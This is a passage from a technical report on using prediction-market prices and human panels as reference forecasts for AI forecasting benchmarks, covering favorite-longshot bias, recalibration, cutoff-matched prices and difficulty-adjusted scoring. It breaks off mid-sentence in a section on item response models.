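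The bias persists in heavily traded contracts. The slope was 0.045 in the least traded fifth of contracts and 0.032 in the most traded fifth, with no steady trend between them. The slope also showed no trend over the ten days before closing, but it fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in early 2025, so the bias may be fading.

Some of the error is a bias toward "yes" rather than a favorite-longshot pattern. For sets of mutually exclusive numerical ranges, such as bands of GDP growth, the fitted line was −1.64 + 0.014 × price. It is below zero at every price up to a dollar, so "yes" contracts were always too expensive. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (2026), a study of 41.6 million Kalshi trades, also finds that traders overbet "yes" in markets that mostly settle "no". In the logit fit, this bias appears in the intercept, a, so correcting prices with the slope alone misses it.

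### How the averaging changes the result on Polymarket

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe calculated what each Polymarket purchase from November 2022 to March 2026 would have returned if the buyer had held the contract until the question resolved. They classified purchases below 10 cents as longshots and purchases at 90 cents or more as favorites. An "event" is a group of related markets, such as the markets on each candidate in an election.

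| What counts equally | Return on longshots | Return on favorites |
|---|---|---|
| Each market | −6.3% | +0.28% |
| Each dollar | −19.3% | +0.83% |
| Each event | +4.1% | +0.39% |

Longshots lose money on two of the measures and make money on the third. Counting each market equally gives more weight to events with many markets, where longshot returns tended to be worse. Spending was also concentrated in events where longshots did badly. The −19.3% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −47% to +8%.

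The same paper reports a much larger figure, a loss of 36.3% on longshots and a gain of 1.9% on favorites. It covers only purchases in which the buyer had posted the offer and later trades gave a price about five minutes, an hour and a day afterwards, all before the question resolved. This excludes everything bought in a market's last day and leaves 38% of the money spent on longshots through posted offers. All longshots bought through posted offers lost 17.6% overall. The 36.3% loss is therefore a poor guide to Polymarket as a whole.

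Prices in this subset were also about 7% higher a day after the longshot purchases, although the contracts eventually lost. A benchmark that scored forecasts against later prices instead of outcomes would have made these longshots look underpriced.

For a benchmark, the error in probability matters more than the return, and the two can have opposite signs. With each market weighted equally, longshots paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied, even though the average return was negative. Errors in the cheapest contracts have a large effect on returns but hardly any on the average probability. A designer who saw the −6.3% return and lowered every longshot price by the same amount would have made the baseline's Brier score worse.

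The largest errors were at mid-range prices. Contracts bought at 35 to 40 cents paid out 5.9 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and contracts bought at 60 to 65 cents paid out 7.3 percentage points more often.

Heavy trading did not remove the bias here either. Bets on longshots lost 29% in the quarter of the data with the most previous trading and 4% to 7% in the other three. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe point out that Ottaviani and Sørensen's model predicts a stronger bias where there are more bettors. However, the model concerns betting pools, and the four groups contain different events.

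### Differences by topic, horizon and trade size

Le fitted the logit curve to trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025, using only prices between 5 and 95 cents. He split the Kalshi trades into 216 combinations of six topics, nine horizons and four trade sizes. The average slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month before resolution, so prices were generally too close to 0.5 at long horizons. The table lists some of his Kalshi slopes alongside results from the other two studies. An unbiased market would have 0 in the second column and 1 in the third and fourth.

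| Topic | Kalshi profit slope (Bürgi and colleagues) | Kalshi logit slope, last 48 hours (Le) | Kalshi logit slope, over a month out (Le) | Polymarket longshot return, per market / per dollar (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.022 | 0.93 to 1.55 | 1.73 | −16% / −46% |
| Crypto | 0.058 | 0.99 to 1.21 | 1.36 | −15% / −13% |
| Finance | 0.032 | 0.82 to 1.07 | 1.20 | −3% / −72% |
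| Weather | 0.031 | 0.69 to 0.97 | 1.37 | −25% / +25% |
| Sports | not separated | 0.90 to 1.10 | 1.74 | +2% / +18% |
| Entertainment or culture | 0.020 | 0.81 to 1.02 | 0.96 | −26% / −19% |

Politics has the strongest bias in Le's data, and the bias also appears on Polymarket, with an average slope of 1.45. But Bürgi and colleagues found that the politics slope on Kalshi was indistinguishable from zero. Differences in how the studies count trades probably explain much of the gap. Le's figures in the table give more weight to larger trades, and when he counted every trade equally, the politics slope fell by 0.33 on average. Bürgi and colleagues counted each contract once a day. They also included prices below 5 and above 95 cents, and looked no further than ten days ahead. A benchmark usually counts each question once, so their method is closer to what a benchmark designer needs.

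Trade size mattered only in politics. On Kalshi, political trades of more than 100 contracts had a slope of 1.74, against 1.19 for single contracts. With those slopes and no intercept, a price of 0.70 would correspond to a frequency of 0.81 for large trades and 0.73 for single ones. The gap remained when Le accounted for correlation between trades on the same event. On Polymarket the gap was smaller and could be due to chance. The Kalshi result is surprising because large trades are supposed to carry more information, and Le doesn't claim to know the cause.

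The individual slopes are much less certain than they would be if the 353 million trades were independent. The Kalshi data include only 850 political events, and additional trades on the same event add little new evidence. Allowing for this makes the standard errors about 50 times larger, and Le estimates that roughly half of the variation among the 216 slopes is noise.

### Weather markets

Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied questions about the highest temperature of the day in a given city. Each event has about 7 to 11 temperature ranges, one of which wins. The data cover 2,189 events in ten cities from December 2025 to July 2026. Horizons are measured back from the hour when the temperature usually peaks.

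Longshots (10 cents or less) were overpriced by only about 0.9 percentage points 30 to 48 hours before the peak. The error shrank as the peak approached, and longshots were slightly underpriced 3 to 9 hours before it. Favorites (75 to 95 cents) became overpriced in the last 12 hours. Six hours before the peak, they paid out about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. This is the opposite of the classic bias, in which favorites are underpriced. Qiu and Qiu suggest that traders become overconfident once most ranges are ruled out, but they have no data on individual traders to test this.

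The change over time agrees with Le's slopes for Kalshi weather markets, which are below 1 in the last 48 hours and above 1 from two days out. It does not agree with the ordinary favorite-longshot bias that Bürgi and colleagues found in Kalshi's weather markets. Most prices in their sample are near 0 or 1. Le's analysis largely leaves out such prices, as does the favorite range in Qiu and Qiu, which may explain the difference.

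Qiu and Qiu also tried to correct the prices by fitting a flexible curve to the data up to May and applying it to 310 events in July. The log score went from 1.4450 to 1.4445, a gain indistinguishable from zero. Most ranges in an event are low-priced and nearly calibrated, so correcting the prices of a few favorites changes the score little. The curve may also have helped less because its only input was the price, while the pricing error depends heavily on the hour.

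Betting against the favorites in July, by contrast, returned 51% after fees. This estimate comes from 184 bets, has an interval from 2% to 103%, and ignores the bid-ask spread. It is good evidence that the favorites were overpriced, but it does little to show that anyone could have made 51%.

### What the bias is worth to a model

Suppose the market price is p and a perfect forecaster knows the true probability q. The forecaster's expected advantage in Brier score is (p − q)², from the formula at the start of the report. Its advantage in log score is

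q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

which is roughly (p − q)² / (2p(1 − p)) when the error is small. Someone who buys the contract at p can expect a return of (q − p)/p.

| Case | Price | True probability | Brier gain | Log score gain | Buyer's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longshot | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.000225 | 0.0034 | −37.5% |
| Favorite | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.0025 | 0.0084 | +6.25% |
| Political favorite on Kalshi, 2 to 7 days out | 0.70 | 0.825 | 0.0156 | 0.041 | +18% |
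| Weather favorite on Polymarket, 6 hours out | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.0100 | 0.028 | −12.5% |

The political case uses Le's slope of 1.83 without an intercept, and the weather case uses the ten-point error that Qiu and Qiu found.

The longshot is the worst buy in the table, but correcting its price improves a model's Brier score the least. Superforecasters beat the market on ForecastBench by about 0.017 in Brier score, and a perfect correction of the longshot would gain about a seventy-fifth of that. A model could remove the whole longshot bias from its forecasts without a visible change on a leaderboard. The gain is even smaller for real Polymarket longshots, which had an average price of 1.17 cents and an average error of 0.23 percentage points. Correcting that error would improve the Brier score by about 0.000005.

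The Brier score mostly reflects errors in the middle of the price range, while the log score gives more weight to errors on longshots and other rare events. The error on the favorite at 0.80 counts eleven times as much as the error on the longshot under the Brier score, but only 2.5 times as much under the log score. The error on the political favorite counts nearly seventy times as much as the longshot's under the Brier score. Returns exaggerate errors on longshots and understate errors on favorites, so they are the best way to find mispriced longshots but the worst way to judge how much a baseline's errors affect a benchmark.

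The log score also varies more from question to question, though, so it doesn't make the longshot bias easier to detect. For the longshot in the table, a perfect forecaster needs about 1,700 independent questions at that price before its advantage over the market reaches two standard errors with the Brier score, and about 2,000 with the log score.

The possible gain across a topic is the average squared gap between the price and the actual frequency. By Le's figures for Kalshi, this is 0.024 in politics, out of a total Brier score of 0.119, and 0.001 or less in every other topic. A gain of 0.024 would be a large advantage in any benchmark, but it is probably too high an estimate for one that counts each question once, because the figure gives more weight to larger trades. It also comes from the same data that revealed the bias, whereas a model would have to predict the errors in advance.

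### Why one correction does not fit all markets

A slope taken from one of these studies can make other prices less accurate. A slope of 1.83 helps with a Kalshi election market a few days out, but it pushes prices the wrong way in a temperature market six hours before the peak. There, it would change a price of 0.80 to 0.93, while Qiu and Qiu's results suggest a true probability of about 0.70. The baseline's expected Brier score on that question would worsen by about 0.04, more than twice the superforecasters' lead over the market.

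Le's description of the 216 slopes predicted a single missing combination fairly well, explaining 71.5% of the variation. But when he removed a whole topic, the other topics predicted its slopes poorly, so a new subject needs its own history of resolved questions.

None of these studies covers Manifold or Metaculus, two of ForecastBench's question sources. Manifold uses play money, so bettors don't give up interest by leaving it in a bet for a year. Metaculus has no trading, so trading costs can't distort its forecasts. Forecasts on both platforms may have their own biases, but a slope estimated from Kalshi or Polymarket prices is weak evidence about them.

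The bias can also change after researchers measure it. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that it may have survived on Kalshi partly because traders didn't know about it, and wonder whether it will shrink now that the evidence is public. A correction fitted to 2024 prices would have been too strong for early 2025, when the slope in their regression was less than half its 2024 value.

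## Choosing a reference forecast when prices are thin, stale or biased

Market prices contain random errors as well as systematic ones, and the random errors tend to be larger in thin markets. Suppose the price equals the true probability q plus a random error with mean zero and standard deviation s. Its expected Brier score is then q(1 − q) + s², which is s² worse than that of a forecaster who reports q. The table compares an LLM whose error is always 0.08 with the prices in two markets.

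| | Thin market | Liquid market |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the price's error | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Price's score, compared with a perfect forecaster | 0.0100 worse | 0.0009 worse |
| LLM's score, compared with a perfect forecaster | 0.0064 worse | 0.0064 worse |
| LLM against the price | wins by 0.0036 | loses by 0.0055 |

The LLM is equally skilled in both markets. On a benchmark that mixes the two, it beats the average price when more than about 60% of the questions come from thin markets.

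We can't measure s directly because we can't observe q, but when two platforms list the same question, the gap between their prices gives a rough estimate. If the two errors are independent and equally large, the average squared gap is 2s², so a typical gap of 0.14 suggests an error of about 0.10 in each price. Errors that both platforms share, such as favorite-longshot bias, cancel out in the gap, so the true error is probably larger than the estimate.

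### Minimum volumes, midpoints and averages

The simplest fix is to drop markets with little trading. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, compared 15 LLMs with prices on Manifold and required at least 75 traders per market. This left only 208 questions in the main dataset, even though it covers markets that resolved over nearly two years, and Kalshi, Polymarket and Metaculus did not have enough suitable questions to add. The rule also did not ensure a meaningful price on the forecast date. The study needed prices from as early as 2023, and at the earliest dates about 55 of the 208 markets had no bets. These markets passed because the rule counted traders who arrived later. A minimum should count only those who had traded by the forecast date.

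A volume rule also changes the mix of topics. In Le's Kalshi data, the median market had 47 trades overall, 127 in politics and 35 in crypto. A minimum of 100 trades would keep more than half of the political markets but fewer than half of those in any other topic. The remaining prices would still be biased, since the favorite-longshot bias persists in heavily traded markets.

Another option is to keep thin markets but replace the last trade price with the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell. If the best offer to buy is 30 cents and the best offer to sell is 40 cents, the last trade may have happened at either price, depending on whether the buyer or the seller was impatient. The midpoint, 35 cents, removes that noise. In an almost empty market, though, the midpoint can be meaningless. Offers of 2 and 60 cents give a midpoint of 31 cents even if no trader believes in that price.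 Organizers can set a maximum spread and treat any question with a wider spread as having no price.

Averaging the price over several days also reduces noise, but the average lags behind the news. If the daily errors are independent, averaging k days divides the noise from s² to s²/k. If the true probability moves by a random amount with a standard deviation of d per day, the average also picks up an error of d²(k − 1)(2k − 1)/(6k). With d = 0.02, the reference's expected score is worse than a perfect forecaster's by these amounts:

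| Reference | Thin market (s = 0.10) | Liquid market (s = 0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest price | 0.0100 | 0.0009 |
| 7-day average | 0.0022 | 0.0009 |
| 30-day average | 0.0041 | 0.0038 |

A week's average removes most of the error in the thin market and makes no difference in the liquid one. A month's average makes the liquid price four times worse. The calculation also overstates the benefit of averaging in thin markets, where one old trade often supplies the price for the whole week, so averaging the seven daily prices leaves that trade's error unchanged. It is better to average separate trades, and the average must stop on the forecast date.

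### Recalibrating prices

A designer with a long record of past prices and outcomes can estimate the bias and remove it. With the logit curve from the section on price biases, the corrected price is

p′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−a − b · logit(p)))

where a and b come from past markets. Le also fitted a more flexible curve, which assumes only that higher prices never mean lower probabilities. At a price of 0.75, it gives 0.886 for politics and 0.691 for weather.

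If those figures are right, correcting a political price of 0.75 improves its expected Brier score by 0.0185. Applying the political correction to a weather price of 0.75 makes its expected score 0.038 worse than that of the calibrated probability, compared with 0.0035 worse if the price is left alone.

A correction fitted on the test questions makes the reference look more accurate than it is. Even if the prices need no correction, each fitted number in a straight-line correction lowers the average squared error on the fitting data by about v/N, where v is the average of q(1 − q) and N is the number of questions. Fitting an intercept and a slope for each of six topics takes 12 numbers. On 200 questions with v = 0.16, the reference's error falls by 0.16 × 12 / 200 = 0.0096 from chance alone, and an honest forecaster would seem to trail the market by that much.

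Fitting on earlier data means using only markets that had resolved by the forecast date, because the outcomes of markets still open then were not yet known. Short-horizon questions resolve first, so the available data provide little evidence about prices a year before resolution. Le found that prices more than a month before resolution needed a larger correction, on average, than prices in the last hour.

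Few tests of price corrections use later questions, and Qiu and Qiu's test on weather markets showed practically no gain. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* analysis of about one million questions and contracts on four platforms. Forecasts generally matched event rates but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. This favors correcting prices only on a few topics with a long record of bias. Kalshi politics is the obvious candidate, although its record covers only about 850 events. Publishing scores against both the raw and the corrected price shows readers how much the correction matters.

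### Blending the price with a base rate

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases, such as how often sitting senators win reelection. A weighted average of the base rate and a noisy price can be more accurate than either one alone. If the price has an error of s, the base rate has an error of t and the errors are independent, the best weight on the price is t²/(s² + t²).

With s = 0.10 and t = 0.20, the best weight on the price is 0.8, and the blend scores 0.008 worse than a perfect forecaster, compared with 0.010 worse for the price alone. In a liquid market, where s = 0.03, the best weight is 0.98 and the gain from blending is negligible. If the designer kept the weight at 0.8 there, the blend would score 0.0022 worse than a perfect forecaster, more than twice the 0.0009 for the price alone.

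The base rate is also hard to choose. In Le's data, 40% of political markets on Kalshi resolved "yes", compared with 31% on Polymarket, so a rate for politics in general depends on which markets the platform lists. Blending in a broad rate also distorts the prices of unlikely events. For example, giving a price of 0.02 a weight of 0.8 and a 40% base rate the remaining 0.2 produces a forecast of 0.096. If the price was right, this raises the expected Brier score by 0.0058. A base rate should therefore come from cases that closely resemble the question, and someone has to choose those cases before the answer is known.

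### Frozen prices and due-date prices

Even an accurate price makes a poor reference if it comes from the wrong day. ForecastBench builds each question set ten days before forecasts are due and shows forecasters that day's price, called the frozen price. Its tournament leaderboard instead bases a market question's difficulty on the due-date price. Dominus compared the two on 3,175 resolved questions and found a Brier score of 0.0843 for the frozen price and 0.0767 for the due-date price.

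The gap of 0.0076 measures what traders learned in ten days. Call the frozen price m₀ and the due-date price m₁. Then

(m₀ − y)² = (m₁ − y)² + (m₁ − m₀)² + 2(m₀ − m₁)(m₁ − y)

If the due-date price is the best estimate available on its date, the last term averages zero, and the gap equals the average squared change in price. A gap of 0.0076 corresponds to a typical move of about 9 percentage points.

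A forecaster that repeats the frozen price seems to lose to the market by 0.0076 when compared with the due-date price. That is nearly half of the superforecasters' 0.0173 lead over that price, yet the forecaster did as well as the market had done with the same information. Conversely, a system that can search the web on the due date can gain 0.0076 by looking up the current price if the organizers compare it with the frozen one.

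A fair reference uses the information that the forecaster could have had, and no more.

| Forecaster | Latest information it could use | Matching price |
|---|---|---|
| LLM with no search and no price | The end of its training data | Price at the training cutoff |
| LLM that sees the frozen price but cannot search | The day the question set was built | Frozen price |
| System with live web access | The moment it submits | Price at submission |
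| Human panel | The day each person forecasts | Price on that day |

FRI told Dominus that it uses the due-date price for the tournament because those entries have tools and extra software. That is reasonable for systems that search the web but too strict for any that don't. The superforecasters made their forecasts over nine days, so many probably had older information than the due-date price reflects. If so, the comparison slightly understates their lead over the market.

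ForecastBench's original design also scored forecasts on unresolved market questions by their squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast. Karger and colleagues reasoned that crowd forecasts approach the truth as resolution nears. But a forecast of 0.5 on a question priced at 0.6 scores 0.01 under this rule and will score 0.25 once the question resolves. Open questions therefore look easier than they are, and while they remain open, a model that copies the market's errors scores better than one that corrects them.

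### Prices matched to a training cutoff

Douven applied this kind of matching to LLMs that answered from memory. For each question and model, the study used Manifold's price after the last bet before the model's training cutoff. Over the 208 questions, Manifold's final prices scored 0.098, its prices at the latest cutoff (August 2025) scored 0.132, and the average of the 15 LLM forecasts scored 0.266.

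| Model | Cutoff | Model's score | Price at cutoff | Gap to price at cutoff | Gap to final price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.273 | 0.132 | 0.141 | 0.175 |
| Gemini Pro | January 2025 | 0.292 | 0.142 | 0.150 | 0.194 |
| GPT-5.4 | September 2024 | 0.347 | 0.204 | 0.143 | 0.249 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 0.394 | 0.232 | 0.162 | 0.296 |

GPT-5.4 seems much weaker than Claude against the final price, but the two are level against the matched price, because GPT-5.4's training data stopped eleven months earlier. Douven reports ratios instead of gaps, which makes GPT-5.4 look better than Claude: its score is 1.71 times the market's, while Claude's is 2.06 times. Gaps are the safer comparison because ratios shrink when the reference is poor.

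The matching is only partial, because the last price before the cutoff is the closing price for any question that had already resolved by then. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 156 of the 208 questions had resolved by its cutoff, so on three quarters of the set the study compared a model that might remember the outcome with a market that had nearly settled. If closing prices were as accurate on those questions as on the whole set, the market must have scored about 0.23 on the 52 still open. A similar calculation for GPT-5.4 gives about 0.22 on the 181 questions still open at its cutoff.

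Those scores are barely better than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. The market had little information that far ahead, but the LLMs still lost to it because they were confidently wrong. On 94 questions that resolved after August 2025, the average LLM forecast scored 0.313, so the market's lead was probably closer to 0.08 than to the 0.134 in the headline comparison. Douven concludes that the gap shows traders really do aggregate information, but always forecasting 50% would also have beaten the average LLM forecast on those 94 questions.

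For markets that did not exist at a model's cutoff, Douven used the opening price, which the creator sets and which defaults to 0.5. If the creator chose a different price, they did so after the cutoff, so it may reflect later news. Removing the doubtful cases cut the market's advantage over the oldest model, Mistral 7B, from a factor of 1.80 to 1.50, but the market still outperformed every model.

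The cutoff date itself can be wrong. The study puts Claude Sonnet 4.6's cutoff at August 2025, but the model's training data extend to January 2026, so it may have seen answers to questions that the study counts as open. For systems that search the web, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that later information can leak in many ways, which makes tests on past questions hard to trust. Using a matched price does not correct for this leakage.

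### Human panels

A panel of forecasters can provide a reference where no usable price exists. The panel has noise of its own. If each member's error has variance v and any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of an average of n members has variance

v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If panel members each have an error of 0.12 and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, a panel of three scores 0.0077 worse than a perfect forecaster, a panel of eight 0.0056 worse and a panel of sixteen 0.0050 worse. Larger panels bring little improvement because their members share many errors. The panel of eight beats the thin price in the first table, which scores 0.0100 worse than a perfect forecaster, but loses to the liquid price, which scores 0.0009 worse. A designer with a limited budget should therefore spend it on panels for questions with thin markets.

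ForecastBench's panel shows how much work it takes to get reference forecasts from people. Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days in July 2024 and gave each one 20 questions from a set of 200. About halfway through, the participants could see each other's forecasts and reasons, discuss the questions and forecast on others. Each question had at least three forecasts and eight on average, and the median became the reference. The researchers also surveyed 500 members of the public, who spent about an hour on 20 questions each. The superforecasters scored 0.096 and the public 0.121. The best LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 when given the frozen price.

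The superforecasters also had the frozen price for all 90 market questions in their set. One wrote, in a rationale that Dominus quotes, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." A panel that starts from the price inherits some of its errors. Organizers who want an independent reference have to withhold the price and ask the panel not to look it up, a request they can't easily enforce.

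Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares a panel's forecasts with Polymarket's prices on the same questions at the same moment, the day before the election. Over 16 races, the superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101. These figures assume that the Democrat won Alaska, which was undecided at publication; otherwise the scores are 0.108 and 0.130. Four races that Democrats won, in Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, account for about 0.012 of the 0.015 gap, and the superforecasters were more confident in the Democrat in all four. Errors in Senate polls tend to run in the same direction across states, so these four results are closer to one good judgment than to four, and they are weak evidence that the panel beats the price in general.

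### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported that AI systems had probably caught up with its superforecaster panel. If the leading system, from the startup Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time (one-sided p = 0.41). The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which FRI regards as the better test of human-like skill because they often concern one-off events.

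A high p-value does not show that two forecasters are equal, because there may be too little data to tell them apart. On market questions, Dominus puts Cassi 0.0220 ahead of the due-date price and the superforecasters 0.0173 ahead, each with a 95% interval about 0.035 wide. The two answered different questions, so their errors are roughly independent, and the 95% interval for Cassi's lead of 0.005 over the superforecasters runs from a deficit of 0.020 to a lead of 0.029. That range includes a human advantage as large as the one FRI measured over GPT-4.5 in October 2025. FRI says that the results fit parity better than an AI lead, but cautions that they may shift as more questions resolve and that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable over time.

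Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published the same month, argues that the race between AI and human forecasters ended two years ago, because AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from July 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells forecasts, but the objection is sound.

The age of the forecasts matters because the market price links two sets of questions. The due-date price scored 0.1003 on the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions, but it averages 0.077 over the whole pool of market questions. Comparing each forecaster with the price corrects for this gap if the 57 questions were simply harder, but overstates the superforecasters' skill if their prices were noisier. An error of 0.10 in the 2024 prices and 0.03 in the later ones would inflate the superforecasters' lead over the market by 0.0091, about half of that lead. Nobody has published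 an estimate of either error, so the old baseline could overstate the superforecasters' skill as well as understate it.

Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams outperform individuals. This understates the discussion stage halfway through the round, but a few days of discussion are a weak substitute for an established team that revises its forecasts for months. Good Judgment's April article adds that its projects typically use 16 or more people per question. By the formula above, doubling a panel of eight would improve its score by only about 0.0006, so the lack of updating over months is probably a bigger handicap than the smaller panel.

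FRI and Good Judgment also disagree about the choice of questions. FRI's examples of market questions include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment points out that sports databases and climate records cover both, so these questions don't test judgment about unprecedented events. This objection doesn't affect the scores, but it weakens FRI's reason for treating market questions as the harder test. Good Judgment also complains that FRI's July post does not examine whether the top systems copy market prices.

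Recent contests suggest that the best bots now forecast nearly as well as current human forecasters. Metaculus recruits a new panel of Pros each season, and their lead over the ten best bots has shrunk from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 in summer 2026. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in late August. A year earlier he wrote that LLMs could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in AI forecasters doing well.

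FRI planned a new superforecaster round for the fall of 2026, in which humans and current AI systems would forecast the same questions. It does not appear to have published any results by early December. Alexander, who had recently talked to people at FRI, still cited the July finding on November 19. Good Judgment expects the results of a single new round to become outdated too. It proposes continuous forecasting instead, with regular updates, several horizons and questions from public and private decision-makers.

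## Adjusting scores for question difficulty

Forecasting questions differ in difficulty far more than AI forecasters differ in skill. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, ran 12 versions of an AI forecaster five times each on 400 ForecastBench questions. The question accounted for 62.2% of the variance in scores, and the version for 2.7%. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) reports shares of 85.2% and 0.5% for seven models, too few to estimate the smaller share precisely. If two forecasters answered different questions, a small error in adjusting for difficulty can be larger than the difference in skill between them.

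### Skill scores and score differences

The Brier skill score compares a forecaster's average score S with the reference forecast's average score R on the same questions:

skill = 1 − S / R

A forecaster's skill score is 0 if it matches the reference and 1 if it has perfect foresight. Dividing by the reference's score, R, overcorrects for difficulty. If the reference gives the true probabilities and a forecaster's errors add 0.01 to its score, its skill score is −25% on questions where the reference scores 0.04 and about −4% where the reference scores 0.24, so the same errors look six times as bad on the easier questions.

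Averaging the ratios from each question is worse because it rewards exaggeration. If the price and the true probability are both 0.8, the formula divides the forecaster's squared error by 0.04 when the answer is "yes" and by 0.64 when it is "no". Errors on "yes" answers count sixteen times as much, so a forecaster gets the best expected ratio by forecasting 0.985 instead of 0.8.

The alternative is to subtract:

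difference = S − R

A negative difference means that the forecaster beat the reference. The forecaster can't influence R, so the difference is as proper as the Brier score. If the reference forecast is m, the expected difference on one question is (p − q)² − (m − q)², because the unavoidable part, q(1 − q), cancels out. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) prefers the difference because the ratio is biased and unstable in small samples. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses the median of the 11 preceding forecasts by other people as its reference, which also adjusts for when each forecast was made.

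Ratios and differences can rank the same two forecasters in opposite orders. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 coin flips and 50 rare events that each have a 5% chance of happening. One forecaster predicts every rare event correctly but can only guess at the coin flips, and averages 0.125. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but improves its coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages 0.099. Always forecasting the base rate would score 0.149, so the differences are −0.024 and −0.050, and the coin-flip specialist wins. If we instead compute a skill score for each half and average the two, the rare-event specialist wins by 50% to 20%. Subtracting the base-rate score adjusts for the level of difficulty, but uncertain questions still offer more room for improvement.

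Scoring by differences removes one incentive to cherry-pick questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster with a good average Brier score should skip uncertain questions, even when it knows their probabilities exactly. An honest forecaster expects to score q(1 − q) on a question. If its average so far is 0.09, it expects any question with a probability between 10% and 90% to worsen that average, because 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Under the difference, a forecaster that knows q expects to score −(m − q)², which is never above zero, so it never expects to lose by answering.

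Forecasters can still improve their scores by answering only the questions whose prices look wrong. ForecastBench limits this by requiring entries to cover 95% of the questions and filling any gaps with forecasts of 0.5.

### Scores relative to other forecasters

When a question has no price, the other forecasters can serve as the reference. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the peer score as

peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of ln p over all other forecasters)

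where p is the probability each person gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose three people gave it 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Their peer scores are 49, 6 and −55, which add up to zero, as they do on every question. An aggregate such as the Metaculus community forecast usually gets a positive score, because a median is more accurate than most of the people behind it.

Peer scores are comparable across questions only if the field is equally strong on every question. A forecaster who enters tournaments full of beginners will look better than an equally skilled forecaster who competes with professionals. Peer scores also cannot measure progress, because if every bot improved by the same amount between two seasons, no bot's score would change. One reckless forecast also shifts everyone else's score. If one of a forecaster's ten rivals gives the actual outcome 0.1% instead of 50%, the forecaster gains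 62 points. The other nine rivals gain as much, so the gain matters only in comparisons with people who skipped the question.

Some researchers also divide by the spread of scores. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) defines the standardized Brier score as a forecaster's score minus the question's mean score, divided by the standard deviation across forecasters. This can magnify trivial errors. On a near-certain question where scores have a standard deviation of 0.0005, being 0.002 worse than average gives a standardized score of 4. On an uncertain question with a standard deviation of 0.1, being 0.05 worse gives 0.5. The measure is still fairly stable. In a study of 515 human forecasters that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, people's standardized scores on two random halves of their questions had a correlation of 0.75.

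### Two-way fixed effects

A two-way fixed-effects model estimates skill and difficulty at the same time:

score of forecaster i on question j = μ + αᵢ + γⱼ + error

Here μ is the overall average, αᵢ is the forecaster's effect (negative is better) and γⱼ is the question's effect. Murphy's simple method for fitting the model starts with every forecaster's effect at zero. It sets each question's effect to the average of its scores after subtracting μ and the forecasters' effects, then sets each forecaster's effect to the average of their scores after subtracting μ and the questions' effects. It repeats these two steps until the values settle. Only differences between forecasters are meaningful, so the zero point is a choice. Murphy makes the effects add up to zero, while the FutureEval model leaderboard puts GPT-4o at zero, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

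The method can compare forecasters who share no questions, as long as other forecasters' answers connect their question sets. For example, it can compare a human panel with a newer model if the panel answered old questions, the newer model answered new ones, and an older model answered both.

| | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 0.08 | |
| Older model | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Newer model | | 0.06 |

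The newer model's raw score is 0.02 better than the panel's. But the older model scored 0.03 better on the new questions than on the old ones, so the panel's expected score on the new questions is 0.05. After this adjustment, the panel leads by 0.01.

The conclusion depends on the older model being equally good in both periods. If outdated knowledge worsened its score by 0.02 on the new questions, those questions were really 0.05 easier, and the panel's lead is 0.03. ForecastBench therefore leaves models out of the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. Random error also builds up with each link in the chain. If each of the two comparisons has a standard error of 0.01, the comparison between the panel and the newer model has a standard error of about 0.014.

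The model also assumes that a hard question worsens every forecaster's score by the same amount, which is not true of specialists. If the other forecasters find economics difficult, one that is good only at economics will get credit for facing hard questions, even though those questions are not hard for it.

### Item response models

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where some exam questions separate strong students from weak ones better than others do. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, adapted it to probability forecasts. They round each forecast to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, which leaves six possible Brier scores per question, from 0 to 1. The probability that forecaster i gets score sₖ on question j is proportional to

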